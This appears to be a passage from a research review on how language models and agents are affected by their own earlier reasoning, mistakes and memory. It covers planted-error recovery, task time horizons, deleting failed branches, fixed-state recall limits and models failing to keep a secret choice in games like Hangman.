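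Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for cases where models found the correct answer but lost it by thinking too long. After each reasoning step, they interrupted five models that reason about images and made them answer. On questions about diagrams, the models reached the right answer and then ended with a wrong one 4 to 8 percent of the time. Across all the tests, stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average.

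Nobody can stop a model when it has the correct answer without already knowing that answer. A model that guesses after every step also has many chances to be right by luck. But luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, and models lost correct answers less often on those (11 percent of the time) than on questions without choices (24 percent). Arithmetic mistakes caused few of these losses. More often, the models reinterpreted the image or made logical errors, which checking the arithmetic would not catch.

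### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A mistake in a chain of thought does not always affect the final answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four models. In one example, the mistake led the model to conclude its reasoning with $20, but it then gave the correct final answer, $18.

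Three versions of DeepSeek's R1 did this on 55 to 78 percent of school maths problems and 41 to 59 percent of harder ones. They corrected the mistake in writing on fewer than 6 percent of the school problems. A small Qwen3 model corrected it in writing on 43 percent of the school problems and 82 percent of the harder ones.

The effect also appeared on newly written problems, whose answers the models were unlikely to have memorised. To test whether the models were ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again, the researchers hid the question or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", and the effect remained in both cases. Hiding the question does not fully exclude a fresh calculation, since the reasoning still contains many of the numbers. The researchers also found a direction in the activations that distinguished these recoveries from ordinary correct answers.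 Strengthening it made the models better at finding mistakes, and weakening it made them worse.

Hidden recovery was much rarer with the models' own mistakes. It occurred on less than 2 percent of problems, partly because the models seldom reasoned wrongly. Even when they did, the final answer was right at most 11 percent of the time. This is probably because the researchers planted errors in problems that the models could mostly solve, and an error like 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to spot. A model often makes a mistake of its own because it doesn't know how to solve the problem, so it can't give the right answer afterward either.

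*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also reports mixed results. The researchers corrupted one step in a model's correct solutions and made the model continue from there. In 45 percent of cases, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error. It corrected the error in writing in 27 percent and got the wrong answer in 28 percent. A language model judged these results. When the researchers used fixed rules instead, the share of wrong answers was 43 percent.

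Experiments with planted errors may therefore make models seem better at recovering from mistakes than they are in ordinary use. They also show that the written record does not fully determine what a model does next, which makes it harder to predict how much damage a visible mistake will do.

### How success falls on longer tasks

Agents working on real tasks also get stuck on their earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from three tests of agents and estimated that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one failed run, an agent on a shopping site kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But nobody had edited these agents' histories, so the agents might have failed for other reasons, such as not knowing what else to try.

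Another approach is to look at how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however much they have already done. If $T_{50}$ is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

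$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The formula predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon should be about 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the general fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

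People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant rate of failure, they would complete about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. They may be better at correcting their mistakes. Ord pointed out that the pattern could also come from mixing people of different ability, because those who complete long tasks would mostly be the more capable ones.

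In early 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the rate of failure to change with the length of the task:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

If $k$ is 1, the rate is constant, and if it is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model and for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He put $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The formula gives these chances of success:

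| Length of task | Constant rate ($k=1$) | AI agents ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Hamilton concluded that models improve as they go, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse. That seems to contradict self-conditioning, but the data do not support so strong a conclusion, because they compare success on short and long tasks and do not show when an agent went wrong within a task. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour on half the tasks and a 10 percent chance on the other half, it will complete 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks. A constant 50 percent chance per hour would give 25 percent for two-hour tasks. The hourly failure rate therefore appears to fall, although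 it stays the same within each task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives evidence of such differences between tasks. On tasks close to its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the rate could fall across METR's tasks even if an agent makes more and more mistakes within a task. The same problem affects the comparison with people, so it remains uncertain whether people recover better.

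The choice of curve matters most for very reliable performance. METR's curve fits about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives a 99 percent horizon twenty times as long. We therefore know very little about how long a task an agent can complete 99 times in 100.

### What still holds for the models of 2026

METR's tests have become too easy for the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less.

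On harder tests, success rates still fall as tasks get longer. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long computer tasks into segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88 percent of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 percent. Over six segments, this leaves 47 percent of Claude's runs and 16 percent of GLM's still succeeding. The paper calls this consistent with small differences compounding, as Sinha and colleagues described. But the match does not show that mistakes in one segment are independent of those in another, because the paper uses the kind of average that roughly gives the overall success rate when raised to the sixth power.

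*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write working three-dimensional simulations. Here too, scores fell as the number of connected steps grew. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it did on short sequences. Its scores fell much less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the decline depends on the software around a model as well as on the model.

Newer agents may also repeat themselves less. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that, in the first 40 steps of long runs, 28 percent of GPT-6 Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Some repetition is sensible, such as rerunning a test after each change to a program. GPT-6 Astra still completed only 48 percent of the 77 tasks.

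It is less clear whether self-conditioning persists in these models. They normally reason before they act, and Sinha's results suggest that this should protect them on a task like the running sum. But an agent that works for hours also relies on files, notes and earlier decisions that it can't easily reconstruct. These three benchmarks did not vary the errors in an agent's history, so they cannot separate the effect of its earlier mistakes from the difficulty of a long task. The 2026 experiments that did alter a model's earlier answers or commands used small models or models with reasoning off. Of the effects in those experiments, the errors that come from building on a wrong number are the most likely to persist in stronger models, because careful reasoning from a false record still gives a false result.

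## Experiments that remove a system's record of its past

Deleting a model's record of its earlier thoughts removes both the mistakes and whatever was correct. Deletion should therefore help only when the mistakes do more harm than the rest does good, or when the model can easily work out the useful parts again.

### Deleting a failed branch

When a reasoning model abandons an approach that isn't working and tries another, the failed attempt stays in its context. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested whether such attempts affect what the model does next. They took 80 chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1 and 160 from OpenAI's open model GPT oss 120B, all of which had ended in wrong answers to competition maths problems. Another model marked where these failed branches began. The researchers cut each chain off after its first or last failed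 branch, and either left that branch in, deleted it, or replaced it with a short summary. They then had the model continue from there eight times.

| Continuations that reached the right answer | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT oss, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
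| GPT oss, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the abandoned branches raised accuracy by roughly 8 to 14 percentage points. The models had already given up on these branches, so noticing that an approach has failed does not by itself end its influence. The models also did slightly better with no information about a failure than with a summary of it, even though the summary told them what not to try again.

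However, the researchers edited only chains that had ended in a wrong answer. Almost any stretch of such a chain is more likely than usual to have contributed to the failure, so deleting a stretch that was not a failed branch might have helped too. The researchers did not delete other stretches for comparison, or test whether deletion harms chains that were going well.

### Losing right answers along with wrong ones

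Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) included both kinds of case in an experiment in *AhaPro*. They gave two Qwen models rebus puzzles, in which pictures, the shapes of characters and their positions stand for a word or phrase. They stopped each model after it had settled on an answer and then identified something that conflicted with it. The model continued either with all its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle, the task and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict.

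Without their earlier reasoning, the models were much less likely to keep a wrong answer, but they mostly replaced it with another wrong answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept 25.0 percent of its wrong answers, down from 56.7 percent, and Qwen 3.8 Max kept 9.1 percent, down from 47.7 percent. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 11 of 60 wrong answers without the reasoning and 6 with it, while Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 7 of 44 without it and 5 with it. These differences in corrections are small enough to be chance.

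When the models had been right, deletion seemed to do harm. Qwen 3.7 Plus went wrong on 4 of 22 such puzzles after deletion, compared with 1 without it, and Qwen 3.8 Max on 9 of 31, compared with 4. Across all the puzzles, right answers rose from 27 to 29 out of 82 for one model and fell from 32 to 29 out of 75 for the other. Deletion therefore made the models less likely to stick with their earlier answers, but not reliably more accurate.

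The researchers also let each model make three separate attempts and then choose among the answers. With its earlier reasoning deleted, Qwen 3.7 Plus found the right answer in 16 of the 60 cases instead of 8, but chose it in only 10 of those 16. A model that starts afresh may therefore find a better answer but fail to recognise it.

### Fresh attempts against repairs

Programming tasks are a good way to test fresh starts because running a program on test cases shows whether an attempt worked. When an AI agent's program fails, the agent usually gets it back with the test results and tries to repair it. Verma (2026) points out in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* that studies often compare this repair process with a single attempt, so they can't separate the benefit of the feedback from the benefit of another attempt.

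Verma gave three small Qwen models 378 programming tasks and up to eight further attempts at each task they failed. Some runs made fresh attempts by repeating the original request. Others added the failed program with either the test results or only a notice that it was wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6 percent of the tasks on its first attempt. This rose to 68.8 percent when it repaired its programs using the test results, and to 74.9 percent when it made fresh attempts. The 3-billion-parameter model also solved more tasks with fresh attempts (77.8 percent) than with repairs (73.5 percent). At 7 billion parameters there was no reliable difference.

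The test results made no measurable difference compared with the bare notice, but seeing the failed program did. Models that saw it wrote a nearly identical program in 33 to 68 percent of their attempts, compared with 2 to 14 percent for those starting afresh. To check whether longer prompts were simply distracting the models, Verma added solved programs from other tasks, and accuracy did not change reliably.

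This comparison favours variety, because a task counted as solved if any of the attempts passed the tests. An agent without such tests would have to pick one program, and as the rebus puzzles show, it might pick the wrong one. Seeing a failed program also hurt better models less. A DeepSeek model that solved 20 percent of tasks at first did 13.8 percentage points worse when it saw its failed program with the bare notice than when it started afresh. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 71 percent at first, the difference was 1.9 points. Verma suggests that a better model's failed program is a better starting point. If so, the harm may be small for the strongest models of 2026, although Verma tested none of them.

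### When failed attempts are worth keeping

A person who has lost her keys does well to remember where she has already looked. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, worked out when a model can benefit from its failed attempts in the same way. They treat a solution as a path through a tree, with several possible next steps at each point. After a failed attempt, the model criticises its work and marks one step as wrong. The score for taking step $a$ after the steps $h$ then becomes

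$$\ell(a\mid x,C,h)=\ell_0(a\mid x,h)-\eta\,n(h,a;C)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $C$ is the record of earlier attempts, $\ell_0$ is the original score, $n$ is the number of times the model has marked that step as wrong, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the model responds to each mark. Each mark multiplies the step's relative likelihood by $e^{-\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1, three marks reduce that likelihood to about 5 percent of its original value.

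The number of attempts a model needs depends on which step it marks as wrong. If it marks the earliest wrong step, it rules out every path that continues from there. Wolf and colleagues prove that the number of attempts then grows only polynomially with the solution's length and the number of options at each step. Without a record, a model that gets each of 40 steps right 80 percent of the time would produce a correct solution about once in 7,500 attempts, and each additional step would make success rarer.

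But suppose the model can find mistakes only in the second half of its solution until it has ruled them all out. Its chance of choosing the right first step then doesn't improve during the first $2^{n/2}$ failed attempts, where $n$ is the number of steps. For 40 steps, that is about a million attempts. This is like correcting later mistakes in a chain of thought while leaving the root mistake in place.

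The proof also assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has already marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues found that real reasoning models do resume from such steps, and that the resulting loops account for many of their failures. Patients with transient global amnesia repeat a question because they have forgotten asking it, but these models loop even though their earlier attempts are still in their context.

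In this theory, a failed attempt affects later ones only through the marks, so the model never copies a failed attempt just because it is there. Verma's small models did copy failed attempts, and their test results showed which input had failed but not which line of the program had first gone wrong. Those experiments don't contradict the theory, but they suggest that its favourable conditions may be uncommon. They also suggest keeping the marks and deleting the attempts, although a model may need to see several failures to find the step that caused them.

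### Models that compress their past

Some language models never keep a complete record of what they have read. A standard transformer's key-value cache grows with the text, which makes long texts expensive to process. Other designs use a state of fixed size. In the simplest version of one such design, called linear attention, the model adds each new key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ to the same table of numbers:

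$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The table $S_t$ stays the same size however long the text is, so older and newer entries overlap and interfere. More recent versions also weaken or overwrite old entries.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that such a model cannot copy arbitrarily long texts. If its state can take $|\mathcal{S}|$ different values and the text is $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, then its chance of making a mistake satisfies

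$$\text{error}>1-\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^{L}}$$

A model with a fixed-size state cannot accurately copy every long text, because two different texts that leave it in the same state must produce the same copy, and at least one copy will be wrong. A state of 1,000 bits can distinguish at most $2^{1000}$ texts, but there are about $2^{1410}$ strings of 300 letters. By contrast, a small transformer can copy very long texts by finding where the latest few tokens last appeared earlier in the text and writing whatever came next.

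Real fixed-state models have states too large for the theorem alone to predict failure at ordinary lengths, but they still did poorly in experiments by Jelassi and colleagues. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as fixed-state models to learn to copy 300-letter strings. The researchers also gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than Mamba, a fixed-state model with 2.8 billion.

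Fixed-state models did much better when they were told in advance what to look for. In one task, the model had to find a short sequence in a longer text and report what followed it. When the sequence was given before the text, the fixed-state models matched the best transformer, because they could ignore the rest of the text. The woman adding her column of figures can likewise forget all but the latest total, as long as nobody asks her about the earlier ones.

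In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) argue that training explains much of linear attention's weakness at recall. They first trained a single layer only to recall pairs of tokens, and it retrieved 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs in its context. They then had small language models with ordinary training copy a passage of 2,048 tokens, giving them the correct earlier tokens at each step. A standard transformer predicted 95.4 percent of the tokens correctly, and DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, predicted 56 percent. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than it would have without seeing the passage beforehand.

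After training on copying, DeltaNet got 99.8 percent right at that length with a state no larger than before, but it became much worse at predicting unseen text. A milder method repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to words that earlier context helped predict. This closed the gap with an ordinarily trained transformer on recalling rare word pairs from far back, and made general predictions only slightly worse. A model can therefore have room for a record of its past and still not learn to use it, much as some models in the sliding-window test made little use of their cache.

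Many current models are hybrids of the two designs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among them, and cites earlier evidence that even a small share of full attention layers recovers much of the lost recall. The linear layers still help build the query that the attention layers use to search the past. The sharp contrast of 2024 is therefore a poor guide to these models.

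All these tests used text that the models had not written themselves. They show which details a compressed record loses, but not how a model with such a record handles its own earlier mistakes. It might copy fewer of them because it retains less of their exact wording, or it might have more trouble tracing them.

### A number that nobody wrote down

Suppose someone asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, and the model says it has. If it really has, it should answer yes to "Is it 4?" only when the number is 4. Over many fresh conversations, its rates of saying yes to each of the ten numbers should add up to 1.

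Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models this way, asking about each number 200 times. Eleven of the models almost always said no, with totals below 0.05. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the 1 expected if it had chosen a number, but its total was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and almost zero for numbers up to 40. It was probably judging how likely a guess was to be right, without having chosen a number. The models said yes most often to 7, which is also a favourite with people.

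The researchers also asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. In 86.5 percent of games, its answers eventually fitted none of the 60 objects on the researchers' list. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a hidden choice. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of weight, size and so on, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent of games, so most of the contradictions must have another cause.

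A number trick gives clearer evidence. The model had to think of four numbers, copy and rearrange them in its head, set one aside, and discard the rest until one was left. The steps guarantee that the last number matches the one set aside. Without written reasoning, the best model gave matching numbers in 26 percent of trials, and most models in less than 6 percent. Models trained to reason in writing did better because they could write the numbers down and follow them, with scores from 36 percent for o4-mini to 100 percent for R1. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later ones face the same problem whenever they write nothing down.

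A number that a model names later is also not evidence that it chose that number earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a way to show this. The experimenter removes all randomness from the model's output until the final question, so every run reaches that question in the same state. If the model then names 7 in one run and 3 in another, the difference must have arisen as it answered. The model may have been leaning towards 7 all along, just as Llama tends to settle on a topic before it starts writing, but that tendency would not be a memory of having chosen 7.

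### When a product discards the model's reasoning

A reasoning model playing Hangman can choose a secret word by writing it in its chain of thought. But according to *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), standard chat products delete this reasoning after each turn. On the next turn, the model has only the public conversation, in which it agreed to play but never mentioned the word.

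Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models on 50 games of Hangman each. After four turns, they split the game into several copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues so far. A consistent player should confirm the word it revealed and reject the rest. The models did this in 2 to 12 percent of games when their reasoning was deleted between turns, and in 82 to 98 percent when all of it was kept. The researchers also document the failure in late-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

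The models failed in different ways. GPT oss 20B tended to deny every candidate, while GPT oss 120B often confirmed several words in the same game. In a second task, the models played a patient with a secret illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness. A student using such a system could reason correctly from the patient's answers and still fail to identify the illness, because the patient never had a specific one.

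Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that no agent limited to the public conversation can both keep a secret open and answer consistently. The proof assumes that the same conversation could fit either of two secrets. It doesn't cover a model that always chose "jazz", or that worked out its word from the exact wording of the user's first message, because such a model could find the same word again on every turn. The result therefore applies to choices that differ between identical conversations. The key-value cache can't recover a random choice once the product has deleted the reasoning, because rerunning the public text recreates only what follows from that text.

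A short private note worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning, and it usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many. When the system made the model update the note on every turn, the model was consistent in 76 to 100 percent of Hangman games. Existing memory systems that search past conversation did little better on Hangman than no memory at all, because the secret word had never appeared in the conversation.

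The errors in these experiments depend on what part of its past the system still has:

| What the system has | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All its reasoning, including failed attempts | Keeps a wrong answer or makes small changes to it | Qwen 3.8 Max kept 21 of 44 wrong rebus answers |
| A fresh start | Gives up right answers, or fails to recognise them among several | The same model lost 9 of 31 right answers, compared with 4 when it kept its reasoning |
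| A summary of a failed attempt | May still follow the failed approach | A summary of the first failed branch raised GPT oss's accuracy by only 1.4 points |
| A state of fixed size | Loses exact details from far back | DeltaNet copied 2,048 tokens with 56% accuracy, compared with 95% for a transformer |
| A claim to have chosen, with nothing written down | Gives answers that fit no single choice | Eleven of 17 models denied almost every number from 1 to 10 |
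| Only the public conversation | Denies every option, confirms several or reveals the secret | Qwen3 235B was consistent in 12% of Hangman games, compared with 98% when it kept its reasoning |

Deleting reasoning between turns may help a model that keeps a running sum, as Sinha and colleagues suggested, because everything it needs for the sum stays in the conversation. But it ruins a game of Hangman in which the model picks the secret word, because the word exists only in the deleted reasoning.
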